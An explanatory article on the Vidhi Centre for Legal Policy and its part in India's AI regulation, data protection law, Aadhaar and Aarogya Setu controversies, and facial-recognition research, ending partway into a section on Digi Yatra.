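# Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy and AI regulation in India

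## What Vidhi is and how India has approached AI regulation

The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy (Vidhi) is a not-for-profit legal think tank in New Delhi. It researches law, helps India's central and state governments draft it, and occasionally litigates. Since at least 2019, its staff have written about how India should govern artificial intelligence. India has no general AI law. For years its governments relied on non-binding principles and on older laws covering the internet, personal data and consumers. Officials first said in July 2026 that they would start drafting rules for AI itself. Vidhi has contributed mainly to work on data protection, facial recognition and the use of AI in courts.

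### Organisation, money and methods

The idea for Vidhi dates from 2009–10, when India was debating a bill on liability for nuclear accidents. A group of graduate students sent a parliamentary committee an unsolicited report on the bill, and by Vidhi's account the committee and the government accepted many of its suggestions. Arghya Sengupta, Alok Prasanna Kumar, Debanshu Mukherjee and Dhvani Mehta set up Vidhi as a non-profit company in 2013. All four are lawyers with Oxford's postgraduate law degree, the BCL, and Sengupta is still Vidhi's research director. Vidhi has its headquarters in Delhi and other offices in Bengaluru, Mumbai and Chennai.

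Vidhi takes donations, which carry an income-tax exemption. Vidhi's *Impact Report 2025-26* (2026) lists three groups of patrons: philanthropic foundations (including Tata Trusts, Azim Premji Philanthropic Initiatives and Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies), companies that give through their social responsibility programmes, and individuals such as the lawyer K.K. Venugopal. The list doesn't include amounts, so it doesn't show how far Vidhi depends on any one donor. Give's *Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy*, a profile on a donation platform, shows a "Bronze" transparency rating for 2023, based on how much information about the organisation is available.

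*From Net Neutrality to IBC & Aadhaar*, a newspaper profile (Agarwal and Rautray, 2018), reported the internet policy researcher Sunil Abraham's view that Vidhi's lack of foreign funding gave it credibility with the government. The profile also reported a Supreme Court advocate's worry about conflicts of interest. Bahram Vakil, a commercial lawyer who recently joined the board, recalled in the impact report that he had known Vidhi as "a kind of go-to for the government".

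Vidhi reaches government in several ways. It publishes independent research, such as its study of facial recognition by the Delhi police. It also takes commissions. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, asked it for a handbook on Digi Yatra, a programme that uses facial recognition to check in and board airline passengers. Vidhi helps ministries and agencies write statutes, including the Insolvency and Bankruptcy Code and the act behind Aadhaar, India's national biometric identity system, both from 2016. Its people also sit on expert committees. Sengupta was on the committee that wrote the 2018 data protection bill, a predecessor of the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023 (DPDP Act).

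Vidhi says, in an undated count, that it has helped the government draft 37 statutes and 40 sets of rules or regulations, and has assisted 88 government projects with research. Help with drafting can mean anything from a memo to a full text, so these totals are a poor measure of influence. Specific cases are better evidence, especially when someone in government confirms Vidhi's role. For example, M.S. Sahoo, while chairperson of the insolvency regulator, credited Vidhi with assisting on the first regulations under the insolvency code.

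Most of Vidhi's AI work comes from a small team, the Centre for Applied Law and Technology Research (ALTR). The impact report lists eight people who worked there in the year to March 2026, with Shehnaz Ahmed as lead. One of them, research fellow Rudraksh Lakra, previously worked on AI governance, data protection and telecom regulation at two other organisations, according to the author's note to Lakra (2025).

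### The 2018 strategy and the seven principles of 2021

NITI Aayog published India's national AI strategy in 2018. The strategy focused on adopting AI in healthcare, agriculture, education, smart cities and urban mobility. Public bodies later used AI for traffic control, forecasting in farming and detection in healthcare.

The question of safeguards got its own treatment three years later, in a two-part paper on responsible AI. NITI Aayog issued the first part in February 2021 and derived from the Indian Constitution seven principles for anyone who builds or uses AI:

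- Safety and reliability: a system should work as its makers intend, with monitoring throughout its life and redress for people whom it harms.
- Equality: a system should treat people alike when their circumstances are alike in the respects that matter to the decision.
- Inclusivity and non-discrimination: a system should not deny a qualified person an opportunity because of religion, caste, sex or another mark of identity, and should not shut people out of services or benefits unfairly.
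- Privacy and security: developers should protect the data on which they train a system and let only authorised people reach it.
- Transparency: developers should record a system's design and workings and, as far as possible, open that record to outside audit.
- Accountability: everyone who designs, builds or deploys a system should answer for their part in it and assess its likely effects.
- Protection and reinforcement of positive human values: AI should promote such values and should not disturb social harmony.

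The principles of equality and non-discrimination overlap but cover different failures. A welfare system that reaches different decisions about two equally poor households for no reason violates the equality principle, even if caste and religion played no part. The last principle is by far the vaguest, and it is hard to see how an auditor would test for it. None of the seven principles created a new right enforceable in court. The second part of the paper, published in August 2021, covered how to put the principles into practice and set out tasks for government, companies and research institutions.

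Vidhi says the ALTR team contributed to the paper "through extensive research", and Anna Roy, a senior adviser at NITI Aayog, spoke of "Vidhi's work with us on AI ethics last year". Roy's statement is a testimonial on Vidhi's own website, but it is good evidence that ALTR contributed, because it comes from the body that published the principles and specifically mentions AI ethics. It doesn't show that ALTR wrote any particular principle, which neither Roy nor Vidhi claims.

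According to Roy, NITI Aayog then chose Digi Yatra to try the principles on a real system, and commissioned ALTR's handbook partly because it had found the team's independent research on facial recognition insightful.

### From voluntary guidelines to a proposed law

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on AI and data protection, changed course more than once, as Mohanty and Sahu (2024) describe in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*. In April 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, MeitY circulated a blueprint for a new digital statute that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems". In March 2024 an advisory ordered companies to get government permission before deploying certain AI models. After the industry protested, the government withdrew the advisory and issued a milder one. An official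 told Mohanty and Sahu that an agency other than MeitY had been behind the first version.

In late 2024, according to their seventeen interviews and other discussions, government, industry and most of civil society agreed that India did not need a comprehensive AI law, at least for the time being. Lawyers were split. One activist thought the state's own use of AI needed immediate intervention because it was more likely to affect people's legal rights, and asked for a review of facial recognition in public services.

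MeitY set up a drafting committee in July 2025 and published the resulting India AI Governance Guidelines that November. Some later accounts date the release differently. *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official explainer from the Press Information Bureau, links it to the AI Impact Summit of February 2026. The Guidelines are not binding. They rest on seven principles, called sutras: trust as the foundation; people first; innovation over restraint; fairness and equity; accountability; understandable by design; and safety, resilience and sustainability. These are easy to confuse with NITI Aayog's seven principles of 2021.

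Fairness, accountability and safety carry over from the 2021 list in some form, but privacy, which was a separate principle in 2021, has no sutra of its own. The sutra "innovation over restraint" has no counterpart in the earlier list. Under it, regulators should prefer responsible innovation to caution, other things being equal.

The committee thought existing law could deal with many of the risks. It recommended a review to find the gaps, then targeted amendments on matters such as copyright and who is liable when an AI system causes harm. It proposed grading liability by an actor's function, the level of risk and the care taken. It also wanted a national database of AI incidents, a risk classification suited to India, and mandatory human oversight in sensitive sectors. For companies, it mainly favoured voluntary measures, backed by audits and incentives. Its action plan lists new laws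 as a long-term measure.

Vidhi has a weak institutional link to this exercise. The committee's chair, Balaraman Ravindran, heads the Centre for Responsible AI (CeRAI) at IIT Madras, and CeRAI's *Vidhi Legal* page lists Vidhi as a collaborator. This does not show that Vidhi worked on the Guidelines.

Binding rules arrived sooner than the action plan suggested. In February 2026 the government amended its rules for online platforms to require labels on deepfakes. *From Guidelines to Law* (Pattanaik, 2026) calls these India's first binding rules specific to AI. In April the government created the coordinating body that the Guidelines had proposed, naming it the AI Governance and Economic Group, and set up a separate committee of technical and policy experts to advise it. Within weeks, officials expected the group to push for a single legal framework covering every company that offers AI tools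 in India, including the developers of language models and chatbots, according to *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies* (Aryan, 2026). The group's brief also included concentrating public funding on a few uses in healthcare, agriculture and education and looking for measurable results within 12 to 18 months.

The government openly changed its policy in July. On 3 July S. Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that rules made under existing laws had met the first concerns about AI, but that new threats might need a new statute. *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns* (Kumar, 2026) quotes him as saying, "It appears that the time is getting right," though he gave no timetable. On 9 July he said that the government would open discussions with different groups and begin drafting. Nadkarni, in *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, pointed out that this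 was a quick change, because as late as December 2025 the stated preference had been to rely on existing legislation as far as possible.

On 13 August the Supreme Court declined to hear a petition for judicial guidelines on the use of AI by the central and state governments, and asked the central government to consider the petitioner's request instead (Shrivastava, 2026, *Supreme Court Declines Plea Seeking Regulation Of AI Use*).

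On 8 October the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper within a month. Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026) reports that it was to be the foundation of a "techno-legal" framework, which pairs legal duties with technical measures. According to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), Vaishnaw put safety first among its subjects, emphasised deepfakes, and expected industry to take primary responsibility for tackling the risks. On 23 October he said that the risks of AI now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

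The paper did not appear that month. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026), published on 6 December, reports that the ministry attributes the delay to developments in advanced AI models, at a time of international concern about AI and encryption. Individual regulators have not waited for the paper. On 30 October, the telecom regulator released draft guidelines on the responsible use of AI in telecommunication systems, which Rai (2026), in *TRAI & AI*, discusses as a possible roadmap for AI governance in India.

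### What Vidhi's authors have argued

Vidhi was writing about AI regulation in general by 28 February 2019, when it called for a legal and organisational framework to regulate bias in algorithms in an opinion piece. This was less than a year after NITI Aayog's strategy and two years before the seven principles. Vidhi followed with pieces on particular uses in 2020, according to its list of AI publications. In one, it asked for defined parameters within which AI could operate in tax assessment. Another dealt with AI in the courts.

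On 23 February 2021, the same month as NITI Aayog's principles, Ameen Jauhar and Abhishek Gupta published "AI for AI – Developing Artificial Intelligence for an Atmanirbhar India" on Vidhi's blog. *Atmanirbhar* means self-reliant, and was the government's slogan for its industrial policy. Officials mostly applied the idea to hardware. AI Now Institute's *Analyzing India's AI Industrial Policy*, which cites the post, describes incentives for chip manufacturing and efforts to attract data centres. Jauhar and Gupta applied it to research, arguing that India needed more of its own on the ethics and governance of AI. There is a fair case for this, because caste is central to discrimination in India and a fairness test that a foreign laboratory designed around race could miss it. Vidhi's talks and recordings also include an item on national capacity, "The Future of AI: Intelligence, Power, and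 the role of 'Technonationalism'". Technonationalism usually refers to the belief that a country's power depends on mastering technology for itself.

In its later work, ALTR takes the more definite position that ethical principles need "implementable measures" behind them, worked out separately for each use of AI. It goes further on facial recognition, calling for legislation or regulation that fixes a system's purpose and scope and puts it under oversight. Its reasons concern the state, namely police surveillance, the risk of religious discrimination, and the opaque, unregulated role of private suppliers in police systems.

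Vidhi's 2019 opinion on algorithmic bias was, in a loose sense, a forecast of the law that MeitY now proposes. But Krishnan and Vaishnaw justified the change by citing deepfakes and cyberattacks, not algorithmic bias. The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that Vidhi influenced the ministry.

Vidhi's concerns and the government's plans may yet diverge on the state's own use of AI. Pattanaik complains that almost all the existing rules bind platforms and private companies. He cites a widow in Hyderabad who lost her subsidised rice because a government computer system wrongly matched her late husband to a car owner with a similar name, and no law required an official to check. Pattanaik wants the new statute to hold the state to the same standard as business, but the framework officials described in April was for companies.

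## Vidhi's part in India's data protection law

Vidhi's influence on technology law is clearest in data protection. India had no general statute on personal data in July 2017, when the government asked a committee under B.N. Srikrishna, a retired Supreme Court judge, to draft one. Sengupta sat on the committee and Vidhi's staff worked for it. Parliament never passed the committee's draft, but the DPDP Act of 2023 kept its main terms. The Act governs how AI systems in India may use personal data, although most of its duties don't start until May 2027.

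### The Srikrishna Committee

On 19 May 2017, before the committee existed, Vidhi gave a presentation on a law to protect personal data to Ravi Shankar Prasad, the minister in charge of MeitY, and suggested a "high-level multi-stakeholder committee" to guide the work. The Caravan's *From Aadhaar to Aarogya Setu, Vidhi's questionable role in technology-related policy making* (2020), a critical magazine investigation, describes the evidence, which is in documents released under India's Right to Information Act. A month after the presentation, MeitY proposed a committee with Srikrishna as chair and Sengupta as a member, and the government set it up on 31 July.

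In December 2018 MeitY told the upper house of Parliament that it had engaged Vidhi to provide "man power support" for the committee at a rate of 880,000 rupees. The reply, as the magazine quotes it, gives no period for that rate. Vidhi claims a role beyond staffing, and in comments on later rules Chaudhuri, Ahmed and Pareek write that it assisted the committee in drafting the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2018. Shankar Narayanan, head of Vidhi's public law team, was one of those who assisted. In a newspaper column, *Our privacy's worth*, he defended the committee's report and Bill as imperfect but honest attempts to solve real problems.

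Vidhi proposed a committee, supplied a member and staff, and helped write the Bill, though this does not show who wrote which clause. One Vidhi employee told The Caravan that the organisation had no technology or data protection team at the time, and that colleagues could not explain how it got the work.

### The "fourth way" and the data fiduciary

The committee submitted its report and draft Bill on 27 July 2018. Vidhi describes the draft as a "fourth way" of regulating data, distinct from the approaches of the United States, the European Union and China. American law leaves much private use of data to the market, European law starts from the individual's rights, and Chinese law emphasises national security. The committee wanted to protect individuals while leaving room for a growing digital economy. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Report Summary on A Free and Fair Digital Economy*,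 the committee tried to balance a person's interest in their data against the interests of the service provider that holds it.

It did this through the idea of a fiduciary. In ordinary law, a fiduciary is someone, such as a trustee, who must look after another person's interests because that person depends on them. To put the individual at the centre, the committee replaced the European terms "data subjects" and "data controllers" with "data principals" and "data fiduciaries", as BloombergQuint's *Srikrishna Committee* explains.

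The new name came with a duty to process data in a fair and reasonable way. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, a research organisation, the committee's reasons were that companies have far more power than their users and that legal processing can still be unfair. Under such a duty, a company could not justify everything it did with a user's data by showing that the user had consented.

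The Internet Democracy Project, a digital rights group in Delhi, questioned the fourth way in its submission to MeitY, *Is the fourth way going far enough?* It objected that the committee had conflated collective values, the limited restrictions on privacy that the Constitution allows, and the interests of the state.

### What the committee said about AI

The committee was hopeful about AI. Its report cited as an example a partnership between Manipal Hospitals, an Indian hospital chain, and IBM's Watson, a system that recommended cancer treatments. An opinion piece in Asia Times pointed out that news of Watson's "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations broke the same week the draft Bill came out.

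Big data was harder to fit into the scheme. Data protection law normally requires a company to state its purpose before it collects data, but analysts often find a use for data only after combining and exploring it. The committee recommended requiring explicit consent where the company did not know the purpose at the time of collection and could not reasonably communicate it, which BloombergQuint lists among its key recommendations. This consent is strange because the person would be agreeing to something that nobody could yet describe.

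The committee deliberately departed from Europe's approach to automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had come into force two months earlier, lets people refuse a decision that software alone has made about them if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It allows exceptions for contracts, decisions that a law authorises and explicit consent. It also requires companies to give people meaningful information about the logic of such decisions.

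The committee rejected both rights. According to the Centre for Internet & Society, the committee accepted their purpose, which was to prevent discrimination, bias and opaque decisions, but thought organisations were better placed to achieve it than individuals. It said that those using automated means to evaluate people should set up procedures to "weed out" discrimination in advance, and that anyone who still suffered discrimination could go to court. The committee also rejected a right to restrict processing, reasoning that a person could get the same temporary relief from the regulator or a court, or by withdrawing consent.

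This argument has some merit, because an auditor can see how a lender's software treated ten thousand other applicants, and a woman it refused cannot. But a researcher at the Internet Democracy Project replied in Asia Times that no system of advance checks can choose for a particular person in particular circumstances, and that the committee trusted state institutions too much. The reply seems right. Audits find patterns but don't get an individual's case reviewed, as an objection does, so the case for audits is no reason to withhold the right to object. The committee's plan also depended heavily on a strong regulator, which later versions of the law did not provide.

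The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan made the opposite criticism of the draft. Its definition of "harm" included denying someone a service because of an "evaluative decision" about them. Matthan (2018) argued that the draft treated every refusal as harmful, even though algorithmic lenders that turn some people down also reach many who had no access to finance before. His argument overstates the definition's effect, because to win compensation under the draft, a person had to show both that they had suffered harm and that the company had broken the law.

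### From the 2019 Bill to the DPDP Act

The government introduced a revised Bill in December 2019. Section 35 let the government exempt any of its agencies on grounds such as state security and public order. Srikrishna said that this removed the safeguards his committee had proposed, and that somebody should challenge the Bill in the Supreme Court. Sengupta defended it as "largely in keeping with the structure" that the committee had suggested. The revised Bill still had no right to object to processing, and the Internet Democracy Project asked for one in *Our submission to the Joint Parliamentary Committee*.

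That parliamentary committee reported in December 2021. Vidhi answered it point by point a month later, in a paper that names Sengupta among its authors. Goyal, Somayajula and colleagues (2022), in *Referencer on the JPC's recommendations for the Personal Data Protection Bill, 2019*, took these positions on the matters closest to AI:

- Algorithms: the parliamentary committee wanted companies' algorithms to be fair and their methods of processing open. Vidhi agreed, but offered new wording. Companies would disclose their algorithms "to the extent technologically feasible" and describe them in terms that a non-technical user could follow. The new wording did not mention fairness.
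- Manipulation: Vidhi opposed adding "psychological manipulation" to the list of harms, because nobody could say where it began and ordinary recommendation systems might fall under it. It preferred to tell users what drives their recommendations and let them opt out.
- Non-personal data: Vidhi opposed putting this in the same statute, and suggested a separate law under the same regulator.
- State agencies: the parliamentary committee proposed that exempt agencies follow a "just, fair, reasonable and proportionate" procedure. Vidhi thought this better than the 2019 Bill, which it said had given them "carte blanche", but asked for a return to the Srikrishna draft.

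The last position is hard to reconcile with Sengupta's defence of the 2019 Bill, unless he meant its structure in a very narrow sense.

The government withdrew the Bill in August 2022. By then it had 99 sections and 81 proposed amendments, according to Oxford Human Rights Hub's *India's Latest Draft Bill on Data Protection*. A much shorter draft followed that November. ThePrint reported that it cut the definition of harm to four items: identity theft, harassment, bodily injury, and the loss of lawful gain or other significant loss. It also replaced the planned independent regulator with a government-appointed Data Protection Board.

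Vidhi's documented role was now that of an outside critic. Kumar, one of its founders, found the new draft "disheartening" and said in a discussion transcribed by MediaNama (2022) that it read as if someone did not care enough to produce a proper Bill. His main complaint, also reported in BQ Prime's *Digital Personal Data Protection Bill 2022*, was that the draft created the Board without explaining what it would look like or do. Economic & Political Weekly's *A Defective Data Protection Board*, which Vidhi lists among its publications, argued that this omission might be unconstitutional because the Bill shut out the civil courts and left the Board as the only means of enforcement.

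Parliament passed the DPDP Act in August 2023. A month earlier, Srikrishna had said that the exemptions for government caused him "great concern", according to IAPP's *Retired justice calls out DPDPB government exemption* (2023). The Act keeps the committee's terms "data principal" and "data fiduciary" but drops the general duty of fair and reasonable processing that gave them much of their meaning. It also drops the definition of harm and the clause on algorithms. Vidhi helped write the committee's draft, so its influence on the Act's vocabulary is documented, but it was not responsible for what the government later removed.

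### What applies to AI, and from when

A company will usually need a person's consent, for a stated purpose, to train or run an AI system on their personal data. The main alternative is a short list of "legitimate uses". PRS Legislative Research's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2023* gives examples such as data that a person volunteers and data used for state permits and benefits.

The Act does not cover personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone was legally required to publish. This exception helps developers who collect training data from the web, but it covers only a photograph that a woman posts of herself, not one that her friend posts of her, and a scraper can't easily tell the two apart. Navadia (2026) calls the exception a loophole that permits surveillance from open sources.

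Research and statistics are also exempt if the researchers meet government standards and do not use the data to make a decision about a specific person. A university could use this exemption to study lending patterns, but a bank could not use it to score applicants. The government can exempt its own bodies on grounds of security or public order, and the Act would then not apply to their AI systems. Under section 17(3), it can also exempt classes of private companies, including startups, from some duties, as JURIST's *India's Data Protection Act Is More About the Processing of Personal Data* (2023) notes.

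Only the Rules of November 2025 mention algorithms directly. They apply to "significant" data fiduciaries, which the government will designate according to factors such as the volume and sensitivity of their data. These organisations must carry out an impact assessment and an audit every year, and must check that their technical measures, "including algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. On a narrow reading, a company could pass this check with a system that discriminates, because the rights that the Act grants are mainly to see, correct and erase data and to complain. Vidhi has no documented role in drafting these Rules, but it sent MeitY detailed comments on the draft.

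The government notified the Rules on 14 November 2025 and is bringing them into force in stages (Press Information Bureau, *DPDP Rules, 2025 Notified*, 2025). The rule on consent managers, services people use to give and withdraw consent, took effect on 13 November 2026. The main duties take effect on 13 May 2027 (Sharma, *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock*). In the meantime, the government has issued an order on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities (India Briefing, *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India*, 2026).

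The Data Protection Board of India is behind schedule. MeitY invited applications for a chairperson and four members in May 2026, but an official said the ministry had not finalised the appointments by 14 November, according to Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). Consent managers must apply to the Board for registration. Verma (2026) asks in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board is ready for them, which it is not while it has no members.

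### A worked example: the refused loan

Suppose a bank's automated system refuses a loan to a woman who had consented to the bank's use of her data. Apart from any separate rights under banking rules, data protection law would give her the following.

| What she wants | 2018 draft | DPDP Act, from May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of her data and its use | Yes | Yes |
| Correction of a wrong record | Yes | Yes |
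| Correction of the bank's profile of her | Yes, according to the committee's report | Not expressly |
| An explanation of the refusal | No | No |
| A fresh decision by a human | No | No |
| Compensation | Yes, if a breach of the law harmed her | No, the Board can only fine the bank |

How much the difference matters depends on why the system refused her. If her file shows someone else's default, both laws work fairly well. She can have the record corrected, and section 8(3) of the Act requires the bank to keep data accurate when it is likely to use them for a decision that affects her. She can complain to the bank and then to the Board. Neither law makes the bank reconsider the loan, so she would have to apply again.

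Now suppose the system marks down everyone from her district. Her file is correct, so a right to correction doesn't help her. Under the 2018 draft, she could have argued that the bank had broken its duty of fair processing, though without an explanation she would have struggled to prove it. Both discriminatory treatment and the refusal counted as harm. A bank profiling customers on a large scale would also have had to assess the risks first, and the regulator could have stopped the processing. Under the DPDP Act, she has almost no recourse. An article in Deccan Herald calls this an "accountability vacuum", since the Act imposes a duty of accuracy but gives no right to challenge the automated process. If the government designates the bank as significant, the bank must check its software, but she has no right to see the results.

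The older draft still had a drawback for her, because it listed credit scoring among the purposes for which the regulator could allow data processing without consent. The Internet Democracy Project criticised this listing.

### Aadhaar and the conflict-of-interest charge

Critics have long objected that Vidhi helped write data protection law while it, or Sengupta, worked for bodies the law would bind. Aadhaar is the main example. A minister told Parliament in March 2018 that the government had paid Vidhi 4.8 million rupees over five years for helping to draft the Aadhaar Act. In April and May 2017 Sengupta represented the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI), which runs Aadhaar, in *Binoy Viswam*, a Supreme Court case about compulsory use of Aadhaar for tax. He also appeared for the state of Haryana and the telecom regulator in *Puttaswamy*, the case on whether the Constitution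 protects privacy. He argued that a right to privacy was "conceptually unsound" and that the proper answer was a data protection statute. The court ruled in August 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right.

The objections began while the committee was still sitting. South Asia Citizens Wire published a list of complaints about the committee's members, which included Sengupta's work for UIDAI and Vidhi's funding from Rohini Nilekani, whose husband Nandan was UIDAI's first chairman. Global Voices (2018) reported complaints that the committee had no civil society representative and that officials had refused to release its minutes. Sanjay Hegde, a senior Supreme Court advocate, saw "credibility issues" in a committee member arguing for Aadhaar in court.

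Vidhi told The Caravan that the "insinuations of conflict of interest are baseless" because the court had decided *Binoy Viswam* on 9 June 2017, seven weeks before the government set up the committee, and because the committee's work went far beyond Aadhaar. The magazine replied that Vidhi had left out *Puttaswamy*, which was still pending when Sengupta joined the committee, and that Vidhi had pitched the new law to the minister while *Binoy Viswam* was under way.

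The magazine has the stronger argument. Seven weeks is too short a gap to dismiss the relationship with a former client, and the law applies to UIDAI even though it also covers many other organisations. The evidence that UIDAI benefited is much weaker. ThePrint reported that the committee recommended that UIDAI act independently of the agencies that use Aadhaar and have a regulator's enforcement powers. Sengupta argued in court that India needed a statute, which is consistent with his helping to write one.

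The Caravan also found that Vidhi's accounts recorded money due from the home ministry: 2.1 million rupees for 2017–18, for an unspecified service, and 90,000 rupees for 2018–19 from NATGRID, a network that links databases for intelligence and police agencies. Two former employees said they had heard that NATGRID approached Vidhi for a project, and one understood that the agency wanted to know whether the privacy ruling meant it needed a law. Vidhi's reply, as the magazine quotes it, does not address NATGRID. The committee's report again showed no obvious favour to the agency. The committee named NATGRID among the intelligence bodies working without a statute, called the lack of one "potentially unconstitutional", and asked Parliament to legislate. But neither the ministry nor Vidhi had announced the work, so outsiders could not judge the conflict for themselves.

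### The Aarogya Setu protocol

The government launched Aarogya Setu, a contact-tracing app for Covid-19, on 2 April 2020. On 11 May, a government group issued a protocol under the Disaster Management Act with rules for the app's data. According to Vidhi's explainer, *Aarogya Setu's Data Access and Knowledge Sharing Protocol, 2020*, its ALTR team helped formulate the protocol.

The protocol allowed the data to be used only for managing the pandemic. Officials had to delete contact, location and self-assessment data after 180 days unless a review committee required otherwise. They also had to record who received data and why. Other government agencies could get data only with names and similar details removed, and researchers only in irreversibly anonymous form. The protocol was to lapse after six months unless the group extended it. Vidhi added that the app had uploaded contact data from only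 12,000 of its 96 million users. It gave this as 0.1%, but the correct figure is closer to 0.01%.

The Week's *Justice B.N. Srikrishna questions Aarogya Setu data collection protocol* (2020) reported that Srikrishna questioned the protocol on the day of its release. Vidhi wrote that the government had made the app compulsory for some groups without a clear legal basis, which probably infringed the right to privacy, and that only something like an act of Parliament could fix this. It also asked for open-source code and for alternatives for people without smartphones. Sengupta said in the Bangalore International Centre's interview *Aarogya Setu protocol (with Arghya Sengupta)* that use of the app should be voluntary.

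The Caravan criticised the order of events. A privacy activist told the magazine that in India private technologists first build a system with the government, and Vidhi then helps write a law to fit it. Aarogya Setu followed that order, running for over five weeks before it had a protocol. Srinivas published ministry notes in *Aarogya Setu Data Sharing Protocol File Notings Obtained using RTI*, which show that a case in the Kerala High Court was one factor in the decision to write rules at all. When the government named the app's contributors in late May, it included Sengupta. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that such volunteers worked without a contract or a conflict-of-interest procedure, so nobody could hold them to account. MeitY later reported that it had ended contact tracing and deleted the data as of 1 April 2021, almost five months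 after the protocol's original expiry date.

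## Facial recognition: the Delhi police study and the Digi Yatra report

In 2021 ALTR published three papers on police use of facial recognition. No client had commissioned them, and one recommended that the Delhi police temporarily stop using the technology. Vidhi then assessed Digi Yatra, the airport boarding programme, with funding from NITI Aayog. That report recommended safeguards for facial recognition but did not call for anyone, including the police, to stop using it.

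### How the technology works

Vidhi's *Responsible AI for All* (2024), the Digi Yatra report, divides facial recognition into three steps. Software first detects a face in an image. It then extracts the features that distinguish this face from others and turns them into numbers. Finally, it looks for a match by comparing those numbers with the ones for a stored set of images, called a gallery.

In 1:1 matching, the software checks one face against one stored image, as when someone unlocks a phone. The person usually knows about the check and looks straight at the camera. If the software wrongly rejects her, she can show a document instead. In 1:n matching, the software compares one face with every image in a stored gallery. Police use it to search for suspects, sometimes in live video of a crowd. The people on camera have not agreed to this and may not know about it. Poor light or a bad angle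 also makes mistakes more likely.

False matches also increase with the size of the gallery. Suppose a program wrongly matches two strangers once in every million comparisons. An impostor at a 1:1 gate then has a one-in-a-million chance of getting through. The Karnataka police had about 2.3 million portraits in their database in 2021, according to a news report cited in *Procurement of Facial Recognition Technology for Law Enforcement in India* (Jauhar and Vipra, 2021). If the police searched a gallery of that size for someone not in it, the same program would produce 2.3 false matches on average, and at least one about 90% of the time.

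### The Delhi study

In August 2021 Jai Vipra of ALTR published *The Use of Facial Recognition Technology for Policing in Delhi*, which examined whether the technology would affect Muslims more than others. She reasoned that it would intensify existing policing, so she looked for the areas with the most police stations per resident.

Vipra laid population figures for Delhi's wards over a map of police station jurisdictions. She treated the least populous fifth, 34 jurisdictions with fewer than 46,000 people each, as over-policed. She then excluded 14, such as Parliament Street, that had few residents or contained important government or diplomatic buildings. Nearly half of the remaining 20 had what she called a significant Muslim presence, meaning an estimated share above the city's average of 12.86%. She concluded that police use of facial recognition would "almost inevitably" affect Muslims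 disproportionately, particularly in areas such as Old Delhi and Nizamuddin.

This method can show where residents have more police stations around them, but even that measure is rough, because stations differ in their number of officers and in how many people pass through their areas each day.

The finding about Muslims is weaker than it sounds, because an area that is 13% Muslim would count as having a significant presence. Vidhi's summary of the study also doesn't give the equivalent figure for the rest of Delhi, so a reader can't tell whether "nearly half" is unusually high. It may well be, because a minority concentrated in certain neighbourhoods leaves most other areas below the city average. Vipra's 14 exclusions are defensible, since a station that guards Parliament has few residents to police, but without them the share could have been as low as about a quarter. Quartz overstated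 the result when it reported that "Muslim-dominated" areas have more police stations than others.

The study did not examine any matches or arrests, so it cannot show that the software misidentified Muslims more often. Vipra also said her data could not prove that anyone had placed the stations to over-police Muslims. Camera locations would have measured exposure to facial recognition more directly. She requested them under the Right to Information Act but received incomplete data for a few police districts. The cameras were unevenly spread, but she could not tell whether the pattern was biased.

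The Delhi police said they had used facial recognition in 137 of 1,800 arrests (about 8%) connected with the February 2020 riots, according to a Quartz report citing Vipra's paper. The home minister, Amit Shah, had said in March 2020 that the technology had identified 1,100 rioters. The two figures may be compatible, because a person can be identified without being arrested, but neither shows how many identifications were wrong.

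Vipra recommended halting the use of facial recognition until the public and its representatives had examined over-policing and equality, and added that even an unbiased system could harm privacy and liberty. Her evidence does not justify the phrase "almost inevitably", but it is a reasonable basis for a pause because the police hold the records that could settle the question.

### The law and the private suppliers

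The first paper in the series, *Automated Facial Recognition Technology in Indian Law Enforcement* (Jauhar 2021), covered the constitutional problems of police use and the risks in the software's design. The third, which Jauhar and Vipra published in December 2021, examined the companies that supply the software.

Jauhar and Vipra had trouble even identifying the suppliers. In July and September 2021 they sent information requests to police in Tamil Nadu, Punjab, Surat and Telangana. Only Surat replied, and it denied having signed an agreement with the Japanese company NEC. But NEC's website announced that it had supplied the Surat police and quoted the city's police commissioner. The police may have used the system without a contract, the contract may have been with an intermediary, or the reply may have been wrong. Jauhar and Vipra did not appeal because they lacked the time and resources.

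They therefore relied largely on news reports and the companies' own claims. The Indian company Staqu offered to find blacklisted people in live video. FaceTagr, also Indian, said its app let officers in Chennai photograph someone on the spot and check the face against a database, which reportedly held 12,000 offenders in 2017.

Jauhar and Vipra worried about what suppliers could learn from police searches. If the police search for a man's face because they suspect him, and later clear him, a record of the search kept by the supplier could still reach an employer, a credit agency or a housing society. India's planned national system would increase this risk, because its supplier would have some access to the national police database of crimes and criminals, or at least to inferences from it. In an article for ThePrint, they added that companies with venture capital could sell the technology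 cheaply to the police and so push its use without public debate.

Jauhar and Vipra recommended publishing the agreements, setting standards for the algorithms, tightening the law on surveillance and involving the public in decisions. The National Crime Records Bureau, which is planning the national system, had already made one improvement in June 2020, when it revised its tender to define more narrowly which databases the system could use. They attribute this change to a legal notice and objections from lawyers and privacy activists. It cannot be credited to Vidhi's ALTR team, which was formally set up only that September.

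### The Digi Yatra assessment

A Digi Yatra passenger registers in an app with an Aadhaar-based check and a selfie, then scans her boarding pass and shares her details with the airport. At the entrance gate, she scans the pass again and a camera checks her face, as Editorji explained in 2024. The Digi Yatra Foundation, a non-profit company, runs the system.

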